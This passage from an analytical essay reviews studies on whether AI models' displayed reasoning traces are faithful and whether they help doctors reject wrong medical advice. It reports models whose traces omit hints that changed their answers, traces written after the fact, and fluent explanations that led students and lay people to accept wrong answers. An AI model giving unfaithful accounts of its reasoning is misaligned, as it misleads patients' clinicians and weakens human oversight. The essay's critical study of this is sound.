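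This is strong evidence against premise 1, because the hint must have produced most of those wrong answers and most of the explanations didn't mention it. Similarly, a physician who ends a case description with "I think this is a panic attack" may get back a tidy argument for a panic attack and mistake it for an independent second opinion. The experiment didn't test tentative suspicions like this one, though, and they might sway a model less than a flat statement that an answer is correct.

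Researchers dispute how much an unmentioned hint proves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper that argues reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and another on how the measured rate depends on the way it is measured. Afolabi and colleagues used a program that searched for particular wording, so they may have missed subtle acknowledgements. No trace can list every influence on an answer, but a physician would want to know about one that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

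In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one reasoning step at a time and ran the model again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They take this as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful, but it is weaker evidence than the results with hints. A well-supported diagnosis should stay the same when one supporting finding is removed, and a model can often work out the missing step again. They also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT, which showed the largest difference, had only eight wrong answers to correct, and average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

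Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger test on 14 language models without tools, most of them small models that anyone can download. They edited medical exam questions by changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding, or reversing a description such as "mild" or "severe". In the 11 models whose traces they could read, after 72.9% of these edits the trace did not mention the new detail and the model chose the same option. The rate ranged from 26% for one medical model to 96% for another.

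The 72.9% figure is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it seems. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. And if a model ignored the patient's age because age made no difference, a trace that leaves out age is faithful. Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence in two other results: corrupting the trace partway through barely changed accuracy, and the models did just as well when they answered without reasoning. These models evidently did not need the visible reasoning to answer exam questions. They might need it more for a difficult case that unfolds over several steps, which neither study tested.

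*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of 150 licensing-exam questions, also found that correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. This could slightly support visible reasoning as a safeguard, since a safeguard only has to work when the answer is wrong. It could also simply mean that a model's wrong answers are less stable, so any interference with the reasoning is more likely to change them. The study also warns that a model can give the same answer repeatedly, or several models can agree, even though the reasoning behind the answer differs or comes after the fact. So a doctor who asks the same question twice and gets the same answer has learned little about the reasoning.

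All of this evidence comes from comparing models' inputs with their outputs. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. Premise 1 is clearly false some of the time, but nobody yet knows how often it is false for an agentic system working on a real patient. Many products also show the model provider's summary instead of the raw trace, so even a faithful trace might not reach the physician intact.

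### Whether a wrong answer leaves a sign

Premise 2 requires errors in the answer to show up as errors in the trace. This is hard to test in medicine, where experts have to judge each step and may disagree. It is easier to test in school mathematics, because a program can check every line.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on artificial word problems. A problem might state how many manatees live in a salt marsh and how many organs of each type a manatee has, then ask for the number of organs in the marsh. A program checks each step of a trace against the quantities it should use. The trace is valid if every step uses the right quantities, the arithmetic is correct, and the last step works out the quantity asked for.

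The models were trained on problems that needed up to 15 operations, and on problems of that length their answers and traces were nearly always both right. On the hardest of the longer problems they were then given, which needed 23 operations, they answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of the invalid traces were correct in form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity, which can go unnoticed when two quantities happen to be equal. A medical model could make the same kind of mistake by using yesterday's potassium level when today's is identical. The result would be correct, and a reader who checked only the arithmetic would find no error.

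The 31.6% measures the validity of the traces and does not directly measure their faithfulness. A trace is valid if its steps correctly lead to the answer, and faithful if the model used those steps to produce the answer. If a model used the wrong quantity, reached the right answer by luck and wrote down the steps it used, its trace is invalid but faithful. A trace is valid but unfaithful if the model recognised a familiar type of problem, guessed the answer and then wrote out a textbook solution. Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure faithfulness.

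The finding also concerns right answers, so it is mainly relevant to false alarms rather than to whether a safeguard would catch wrong answers. On about 18% of the hardest problems, the model gave a right answer with an invalid trace. A reader who rejected every answer with an invalid trace would have rejected these right answers too.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately bad traces. When each training problem came with a trace from an unrelated problem, the models still solved 82% of new problems of up to 15 operations, though none of the traces they wrote was valid. Most of that success came from short problems, and on the longest ones the models did little better than if they had always answered zero. Lightly scrambling the training traces did not reduce accuracy at all, and those models scored 60% on the hardest problems, again without one valid trace. A trace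 can therefore help a model reach the right answer while making no sense to a reader. The models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than the systems doctors use, so the percentages do not carry over to medicine. However, the traces also became less trustworthy as the problems became less familiar. That pattern may carry over, and it would matter because doctors are most likely to want advice on unfamiliar cases.

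Premise 2 is also weaker in medicine than in mathematics. In these word problems, combining the right quantities correctly guarantees the right answer, so a wrong answer means the reasoning contains a mistake. But a doctor or a model can reason soundly from everything in the chart and still be wrong, because the disease presented unusually or a test result was false. Even a faithful trace then contains no error for the physician to notice.

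In other cases the only sign is an omission, as when o3 without tools never mentioned the asthma. But some mistakes leave a plain sign. Xu and colleagues changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, and a small Llama model kept writing about the acute form. Anyone who compared the trace with the question would see that the model had misread it. But neither Xu and colleagues nor Afolabi and colleagues counted how many wrong answers came with a mistake that a physician could see, so we can't tell from their studies how often premise 2 holds.

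### What a tool call leaves hidden

Tool calls only partly avoid the problem of faithfulness. A log can show that the model searched for "adenosine safety in asthma SVT" and that the search returned something, but not why the model searched for the risks of adenosine rather than those of verapamil, or why it stopped after one search. If the model writes a reason for its choice, that reason is part of the trace and may be as unfaithful as any other step.

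The wording of a search affects what comes back. A query about the dangers of a drug will mostly return documents about its dangers. A model that had already selected verapamil could have run the same search to support its decision, and the physician would see an identical log. The log also does not show whether the result influenced the answer. Researchers could test this by replacing the guideline passage with one that permits adenosine with caution and checking whether the recommendation changes. If the model still chose verapamil for the same stated reason, the search result probably did not influence the recommendation.

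A tool call is therefore good evidence of what the tool returned but weak evidence of how the model reached its recommendation, and Premise 1 requires evidence of both.

### Checking the claims instead of the reasoning

Defenders of visible reasoning can reply that premise 1 is too strong. Mathematicians often guess a result before they can prove it, and their colleagues check the proof without asking how they found it. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and explain the diagnosis only afterwards. The explanation is still useful if somebody else can check its claims, such as that the patient has asthma, the rhythm is regular, or a guideline advises against the drug. By the same reasoning, a trace needs to give the facts and evidence that would justify the recommendation, whether or not they produced it.

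This is a good reply, and it fits the FDA's recommendation that professionals be able to see the inputs, the sources and how the logic applies to the patient. Developers can provide all of that without a true record of what happened inside the model.

The reply makes premise 1 unnecessary when a physician is checking a single recommendation, and it preserves part of premise 2. If a wrong answer rests on a false claim about the patient or the evidence, and the trace states that claim, the trace contains a sign of the error even if the model reached its answer some other way. In the hint experiment, an explanation that defends the wrong option probably has to misstate or overstate something, and a physician could catch that without knowing about the hint. The reply does not help when the trace leaves out an important fact, or when every claim is true and the conclusion is still wrong.

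Faithfulness still matters to a physician who wants to draw conclusions about the system. Checking the claims about the asthma patient can justify giving her verapamil, but it does not justify believing that the model will check for contraindications in the next patient, because the check described in the trace may not have affected the answer. Cognitive trust depends on that belief. An unfaithful trace can also list true and relevant facts while omitting an improper influence on the answer, such as the patient's sex.

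In the invented example, dropping premise 1 and leaving everything else at 80% raises the number of errors caught from 33 to 41 out of 100. The reply doesn't support premises 3 to 5, and it probably makes them harder to satisfy. A physician now has to compare each claim with the chart, the ECG and the guideline, and then think about what the trace has left out, rather than only ask whether the reasoning sounds right.

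## Whether displayed reasoning helps clinicians reject wrong answers

Premises 3 to 5 are about what the physician does, and one experiment can test all three together. Researchers would give two groups of clinicians the same wrong advice, show the reasoning to only one group, and count how many in each group reject the advice. If displayed reasoning is a safeguard, the group that sees it should reject the advice more often.

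No experiment has yet tested whether seeing a full agentic trace helps clinicians reject wrong answers. Yan and colleagues came closest, but their physicians ranked answers from three different systems instead of accepting or rejecting one. The other experiments used explanations that ordinary language models wrote without tools, usually no more than about 200 words long. They test whether clinicians can use written reasons to catch a mistake, but not whether a guideline passage or a calculator result would help.

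### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

The most favourable result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a study of 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and one or two CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The rest saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no justification, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

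| Format of the advice | Radiologists | AI's diagnosis right | Gain in accuracy over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Advice followed when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

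The step-by-step explanations were the only format that clearly improved on working without AI. They also beat the short answers by 7.2 percentage points, though the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the real advantage could be very small.

The last column of the table shows that radiologists followed wrong advice at nearly the same rate whether they saw a step-by-step explanation or a short answer. This does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The explanations look protective only when compared with the ranked list, which performed very poorly. The researchers suggest that five named options give physicians a false impression of completeness, so they stop considering others.

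The comparison of wrong answers also rests on very few cases. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in 4 of the 20 cases, so the 23 radiologists assessed wrong advice 92 times and accepted it 28 times (30.4%). The 30.6% for the short answers fits 22 of 72 assessments, which would be three cases. With numbers this small, the explanations could have raised or lowered acceptance by about 14 percentage points without the experiment detecting it. The two formats may also have failed on different cases. And since the radiologists gave no diagnosis before they saw the advice, they may have reached some of the 28 wrong diagnoses without it.

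The step-by-step group did better partly because it received better advice. Asking GPT-4 to explain itself step by step gave it one more right answer in 20. Radiologists got about 90% of cases right when the advice was right and at most about 70% when it was wrong, so one extra right answer would add between 1 and 4.5 points to their accuracy, a good part of the 7.2-point gain. Radiologists also followed right advice more often when it came step by step, at least 91% of the time, compared with 90% or less for the short answers. The explanations may therefore have reduced under-reliance, a real benefit but separate from helping radiologists catch errors.

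When a step-by-step diagnosis was correct, errors in the explanation made little difference to whether radiologists followed it. They followed it 94.0% of the time when the explanation contained a mistake, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was also correct. If they had been relying on the steps to judge the diagnosis, the mistakes should have put some of them off. Perhaps they noticed the mistakes and still recognised the diagnosis as correct. Whether or not they noticed, they probably based their decision on the diagnosis itself.

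Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of accounting for the difference in the AI's accuracy between formats. A regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right still favoured step-by-step explanations over short answers (P = 0.016). But when they kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The sentence reporting this second result is garbled, but it appears to give an accuracy of 94.0% for the step-by-step group, 95.8% for the ranked list, 89.6% for the short answer and 77.6% for no AI. Scores that high suggest that the AI was right in nearly all of these cases, so the second analysis provides little evidence about whether clinicians reject wrong advice. Neither analysis changes the last column of the table.

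The "step-by-step" text shown to these radiologists was also less like a reasoning trace than its name suggests. In the published example, GPT-4's first sentence gives the diagnosis, metastatic eye cancer, and the text then lists findings to justify it.

The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, even though results differed widely between formats. GPT-4's own answers were more accurate than the radiologists' in every group.

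### Skin disease: lay people and primary care physicians

In the radiology experiment, the format of the advice changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using one program to make the predictions and varying only what accompanied them. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures below are from the 2025 version.

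The program classified photographs of skin. Participants saw its prediction with only a confidence figure, with a heat map of the important parts of the image, with similar images, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. GPT-4V was explaining another program's prediction, so its text could not be a faithful account of how that prediction was made. Premise 1 of the safeguard argument was therefore false, and the experiment tested whether people could use the explanation anyway.

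The first group was 623 people without medical training, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was always right on ten of them and wrong on the other two. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
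| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. They seem to have made lay people follow the prediction more, without making them better at telling good predictions from bad. The written explanations still gave the best overall accuracy because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If their effects had stayed the same, they would have been no better than a prediction alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

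Xu, Hu and colleagues observe that the explanations rarely described signs that were not in the photograph. More often, they applied real criteria for melanoma, such as an irregular border, to ambiguous features. A reader without training cannot judge how irregular a border must be to meet the criterion.

The second group, 153 primary care physicians, had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin diseases. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI's help and about 33% of the time with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

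Xu, Hu and colleagues call the physicians resilient, and Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "were not tripped up" by incorrect assistance. But their accuracy had little room to fall. The AI was wrong on only two or three photographs per physician. If physicians did about as well on those as on the rest, they averaged less than a third of a correct answer each on those photographs before seeing the AI's advice. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, though by the usual definition that physician over-relied.

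The study's second measure, the share of "deferential" participants, has the same weakness. Participants count as deferential if they were wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still miss both or all three of those photographs, and so count as deferential, about three times in four.

The physicians' accuracy rose most with the bare prediction, by 25.8 percentage points, and least with the written explanation, by 17.7 points. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). The result doesn't support the idea that physicians need the reasons to use the advice well, but it doesn't show that reasons hinder them either.

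Confidence matched accuracy much better among physicians who read written explanations than among those without AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08), and this benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A physician who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis is more likely to order a test or ask a colleague, so explanations could prevent some harm even if they don't change the diagnosis. The experiment ended with the diagnosis, so it didn't test this.

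### A model of persuasion

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a school attached to a large hospital in Wuhan, China. The paper often calls them physicians. Each student worked through 15 written cases and chose among five drugs. GPT-4o, without tools, supplied the advice. It was right on 73.4% of the cases in the question bank, while the students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test from the same bank.

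The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, first on their own and again after seeing the AI's advice. They earned more money when they put more points on the right drug. The study randomly varied whether they saw a recommendation alone or one with a paragraph of medical reasoning, and whether the AI named a single drug or gave probabilities for its top two.

When the AI was right, students who read an explanation put an average of 93.7% on the right drug, 6.3 percentage points more than those who saw only the recommendation (87.4%). When the AI was wrong, they put 9.4% on the right drug, 4.9 points less than the recommendation-only group (14.3%). Another draft of the same study, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. The directions are the same, but the sizes depend on the analysis.

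Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how an explanation changes belief. It starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and adds a term for persuasion. Expressed as odds, the model is

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{(n-1)\,\mu}{1-\mu}\times e^{\lambda q}.$$

Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to the recommended drug before seeing the advice, and *π* is the probability afterwards. The number of options, *n*, is 5, and the AI's accuracy, *μ*, is 0.73. The middle fraction is how much a recommendation from such an AI should count, assuming its mistakes are spread equally among the other four drugs. The last term, exp(*λq*), is the extra weight the explanation adds. The student's impression of the explanation's quality, *q*, runs from 0 to 1, and *λ*, which is positive, measures how easily explanations sway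 that student.

Suppose a student gives adenosine a 10% chance of being the right drug for the asthma patient, and the AI recommends it. The odds start at 1 to 9. The recommendation alone multiplies them by about 10.8, which brings the probability to 55%. If *λ* is 1 and the student gives the explanation a rating *q* of 0.7, the explanation multiplies the odds by exp(*λq*), or about 2, and the probability rises to 71%, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

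The harm comes from assuming that *q* is the same on average for right and wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for both because it is given only the case, not the correct answer. Under this assumption, explanations push belief towards the AI's answer by the same factor whether or not that answer is correct.

The students' answers roughly fit this. The researchers used each student's change in belief to calculate the AI accuracy that the change implied.

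| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| With explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| True accuracy | 73% | 73% |

Explanations multiplied the weight of the advice, measured in odds, by about 1.4 when the advice was right and 1.2 when it was wrong. That difference was too small to protect students from wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues stress that students treated the explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. But the table shows that 10.9 of those points were there without any explanation, so most of the excess trust came with the recommendation itself.

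The model does not allow for an explanation that makes a reader trust the advice less than no explanation would. Because *λ* is positive and *q* cannot be negative, exp(*λq*) is never less than 1, so even a terrible explanation can at worst have no effect. Real readers do sometimes lose trust after reading an explanation, as the physicians in the study by Yan and colleagues seem to have done when they rejected a trace. Displayed reasoning can work as a safeguard only if it can lower trust in this way.

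Explanations did the most harm when students had first chosen the right drug and the AI then recommended a wrong one. Of these students, 35.7% ended with the right drug if they saw only the recommendation, compared with 21.3% if they also read the explanation. Explanations helped most when students had first chosen a wrong drug and the AI recommended the right one. Of these students, 88.4% ended with the right drug if they read the explanation, compared with 74.6% if they did not.

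Khanna and colleagues also expected probabilities to make students more cautious, but they report the opposite. Explanations of wrong advice lowered the percentage students put on the right drug by 6.6 points when the AI gave probabilities and by 3.1 when it named one drug. However, the difference between those two effects is small enough to be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities with an explanation still put more on the right drug (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation without one (10.4%), so the explanation removed only part of the benefit of showing probabilities.

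### Misleading explanations for preclinical students

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that wrong explanations did harm and correct ones brought no matching benefit. They randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not begun their main clinical rotations to three groups of 37, and all answered 25 questions in the style of the American licensing exam. One group had no AI help, one read correct AI-generated explanations, and one read explanations that the researchers had deliberately made plausible but wrong. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, gives the results by group.

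| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (scale up to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Students' confidence rose by the same amount whether the explanation was right or wrong. Those who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could no longer rely on doubt to know when to ask for help.

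An accuracy of 21% is about what guessing among five options would produce, so these students could hardly answer the questions at all. With misleading explanations, they chose one particular wrong option in about 64% of all their answers. Equally persuasive correct explanations should have led them to the right option about as often, yet accuracy reached only 23%. Perhaps the misleading explanations argued for a specific answer, while the correct ones described the medicine without pointing to an option. If so, the explanations differed in more than their truth, and the experiment doesn't show that wrong explanations are generally more persuasive than correct ones.

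The control group also received no AI advice, so the drop from 21% to 9% combines the effects of receiving a wrong answer and reading reasons for it. Khanna and colleagues could separate the two effects because their comparison group saw the same recommendations without the reasons.

An editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, compares the trial with a survey of 372 senior medical students who used AI on the wards for a year under supervision. Students who used it more later reported better knowledge of AI, and those with better knowledge later scored higher on critical thinking. The editorial suggests that supervision and active work on a case may explain why the two studies' results differ. However, the survey relied on students' self-reports and did not record whether they rejected wrong advice.

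### Expertise as protection

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference between these results. The lay people and students did worse when the AI's wrong answers came with explanations, but the radiologists and primary care physicians did not. Zewe reports that, according to Xu, the skin study's lead author, clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while non-experts use the explanation to form their opinion.

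This account makes sense, but the skin study is an awkward test of it, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time seldom have the right diagnosis in mind. A better comparison in the same study uses 320 medical students, who diagnosed the same diseases. The share who were deferential was modestly higher among students than among physicians, by about 7 percentage points after adjustment. Part of that difference could arise because people who know less get more of the hard photographs wrong.

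In an experiment on ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the researchers invented the AI's suggestions and gave no reasons for them. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians. However, experience gave only partial protection in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and training did not stop planted errors from lowering physicians' scores in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

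In other experiments with X-rays, explanations did not reliably help clinicians reject wrong answers. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of AI explanation, and explanations in words led to over-reliance. The most useful kind combined words with a map of the relevant parts of the image, which gave readers something to compare with the X-ray. Explanations did harm when the AI's answer was right but the explanation contained a lot of wrong information. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger experiment that randomly gave explanations to half of 457 hospital clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure. A biased AI could still mislead the clinicians who saw explanations.

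Expertise seems to protect clinicians from wrong answers when they know enough to judge the particular answer. Job title is a poor guide to that knowledge, since a family doctor looking at a rare skin lymphoma may be closer to a student than to a dermatologist. The protection doesn't seem to depend on whether the AI shows its reasoning. The radiologists who saw only a short answer rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, and so did those who read step-by-step explanations. Both groups could see from the scan that the diagnosis did not fit.

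One result suggests that knowledge does not always help. Khanna and colleagues divided their students by how often their first choices were right and by how sure they were. When the AI was wrong, explanations did the most harm to students with above-average knowledge and below-average confidence. These students put 22.4% on the right drug when they saw only the wrong recommendation, and 10.0% when they also read the reasons. The analysis was exploratory and the estimate is imprecise, but the result fits the model, in which an explanation can most sway someone who leans towards the right answer without being sure of it. Many good doctors are in that position with a difficult patient, which is when they are most likely to consult an AI.

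### Why the results differ

The experiments also asked different questions, and some of their disagreement disappears once the comparisons are side by side.

| Experiment and participants | Comparison group saw | Same AI accuracy in both groups? | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues: radiologists | Short answer | No | Followed the advice 30.4% of the time, against 30.6% |
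| Xu, Hu and colleagues: primary care physicians | Prediction only | Yes | No clear change in accuracy, from a very low start |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues: lay people | Prediction only | Yes | Accuracy fell 21.1 points, against 14.6 |
| Khanna and colleagues: clinical students | Recommendation only | Yes | Put 9.4% on the right drug, against 14.3% |
| Teng and colleagues: preclinical students | No AI | No AI to compare | 9% right, against 21% |

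Written reasons did not clearly help people reject a wrong answer in any of these studies, compared with seeing the answer alone. The results range from no detectable effect among doctors to harm among students and lay people. Spitzer and colleagues ran the only experiment that reports better error-catching, but the comparison was with a ranked list rather than the answer alone, and the overall gain came partly from better advice.

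The task matters as well as the person, because a reason is easier to reject when the reader can both see the evidence and understand it. The radiologists had a scan, which was evidence independent of anything GPT-4 wrote. The students in the Chinese drug experiment had only a short written case and their memory, and the explanation discussed the same few facts. If they did not know how a drug worked, they had nothing to compare the reasoning with. Lay people had the photograph of the mole but could not interpret it.

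Explanations still raised average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points in the drug experiment, because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong. If they helped as much when the AI was right and hurt as much when it was wrong, they would improve accuracy on average as long as the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. A hospital with an accurate system could reasonably show explanations because they persuade doctors to accept good advice, but the same persuasion makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

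An agentic trace might do better because it can contain things that count against the answer, such as a first idea that the model dropped or a risk score that conflicts with the guideline it found. These experiments could not test this, because nearly every wrong answer in them came with a tidy argument in its favour. The agentic model's trace for the asthma patient would have reminded a doctor of her asthma even if the model had recommended adenosine. Doctors sometimes use such signs, as a few of the rejections in the study by Yan and colleagues showed, but they can only do so if the product displays them. A summary that presents just the final line of argument would read much like the explanations that misled the students.

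## Why readers miss errors in a reasoning trace

The experiments on clinicians mostly recorded whether they accepted a wrong answer, and seldom whether they noticed an error in the reasoning. Experiments on general readers can measure noticing separately, because researchers can plant an error at a known point in the text and ask readers whether they see one. These readers were online workers and students, so the results may not fully apply to doctors.

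### Errors planted in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 American online workers one case each. Each case had a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning traces intact and added one error to each of the others. For an omission, they deleted a step that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one. For an invented detail, they added something plausible that was in neither the picture nor the description.

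Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
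| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When there was no error, 15.5% of readers still reported one. Compared with that baseline, an omission raised reports by only about 24 percentage points, while a contradiction raised them by 54 and an invented detail by 51. These readers were also asked directly about errors. A doctor reading a trace on a ward might catch fewer without that prompt, though a doctor also has more reason to care.

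Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) and negatively with reporting errors (−0.45). Among readers whose case contained a planted error, those who reported one gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as readers of intact reasoning. So people who saw a flaw did trust the system less, and the main difficulty was seeing it. We can't tell from the ratings which came first. Someone may distrust the system because of an error, or look for an error because they already distrust it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that agreement makes people less attentive.

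### A missing drug allergy

Suppose a patient with pneumonia has a severe penicillin allergy on record. The model's trace describes the fever and chest X-ray, identifies the likely bacteria, gives amoxicillin as a usual first choice, and recommends it at a dose adjusted for the patient's kidneys. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, and the trace never mentions the allergy, though every sentence in it may be true.

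Because the trace omits the allergy, it gives the doctor nothing to look up, and the doctor has to think of allergies unprompted. If the trace had described the allergy in one step and listed "no known allergies" in another, a careful reader could have found the conflict within the trace. If it had included an invented course of amoxicillin that the patient had taken safely last year, a doctor could have looked for that in the chart.

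Doctors should be better than Park's online workers at noticing missing steps, because they learn to ask about allergies, pregnancy, kidney function and other medicines before prescribing anything. They should therefore notice a missing allergy more easily than a missing trip abroad that makes malaria possible, since they don't ask about travel before every prescription. But doctors also leave out normal findings when they talk to each other, so they may assume that the model checked for allergies and found none. Park and colleagues suspect that their own readers may similarly have thought the missing step too obvious to write down.

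The missing allergy also differs from the step that Park and colleagues deleted, because it makes the recommendation itself dangerous. They kept the verdict, so it could still be right even though the argument was incomplete. A doctor who knows the patient may catch the allergy error from the word "amoxicillin" without reading any of the trace.

When Park and colleagues had AI models look for the same errors, the models also did worst on omissions, catching 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. The wording of the request made a large difference. One model found 31% of omissions when asked simply to find errors and 79% when given definitions of the three kinds of error, and it wrongly flagged 20% of intact reasoning both times. When told to look for a missing premise, it found 90% of omissions but wrongly flagged half of the intact reasoning. Someone who already suspects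 an omission seems able to find it. Park and colleagues did not try the same instructions on people.

Park and colleagues also argue that omissions are the most common error in the reasoning that models normally write, which would make poor detection more serious. Their evidence is weak. They put omissions at 56% to 68% of the reasoning they examined, but in a smaller check only 23% of GPT-5.2's reasoning had an error of any kind. The first figure may be a share of errors rather than of all reasoning. The AI judge behind both figures also wrongly flagged about 20% of intact reasoning, so many of the 23% could be false alarms.

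### Short traces with one wrong step

Readers can be very good at finding errors under easier conditions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them traces of about four steps, some with a single wrong calculation or false premise. In plain step-by-step text, readers identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time, which fits 21 of 22 attempts, and wrongly reported an error in only 7.7% of correct traces.

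The layout of the trace affected how often readers found the faulty step. When the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, readers found the error only 57.1% of the time, yet slightly more of them chose this format as their favourite than chose plain steps. People may like a layout that looks organised. False-alarm rates also differed between formats, but with about 25 correct traces per format, chance could explain the difference.

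None of the errors Lim and colleagues planted were omissions, and the readers had everything they needed to check a step, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem. A doctor checking a dose calculation against the patient's weight is in much the same position. An agentic trace with a dozen searches and an image reading is far harder to check.

### Hard science problems

Palod and colleagues studied readers who mostly could not check the answers. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some science and gave each eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgement.

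Of the five groups of 25, one saw only R1's answer. The other four also saw either R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

The paper gives each group's precision, *P*, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and its recall, *R*, the share of right answers that participants accepted. Because half of all the answers were right, the share of wrong answers that participants accepted is

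$$W=\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}.$$

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 40.9% |

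Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates of accepting wrong answers: 54.2% with no explanation, 54.0% with a trace and 46.9% with arguments on both sides. By either calculation, the trace made almost no difference.

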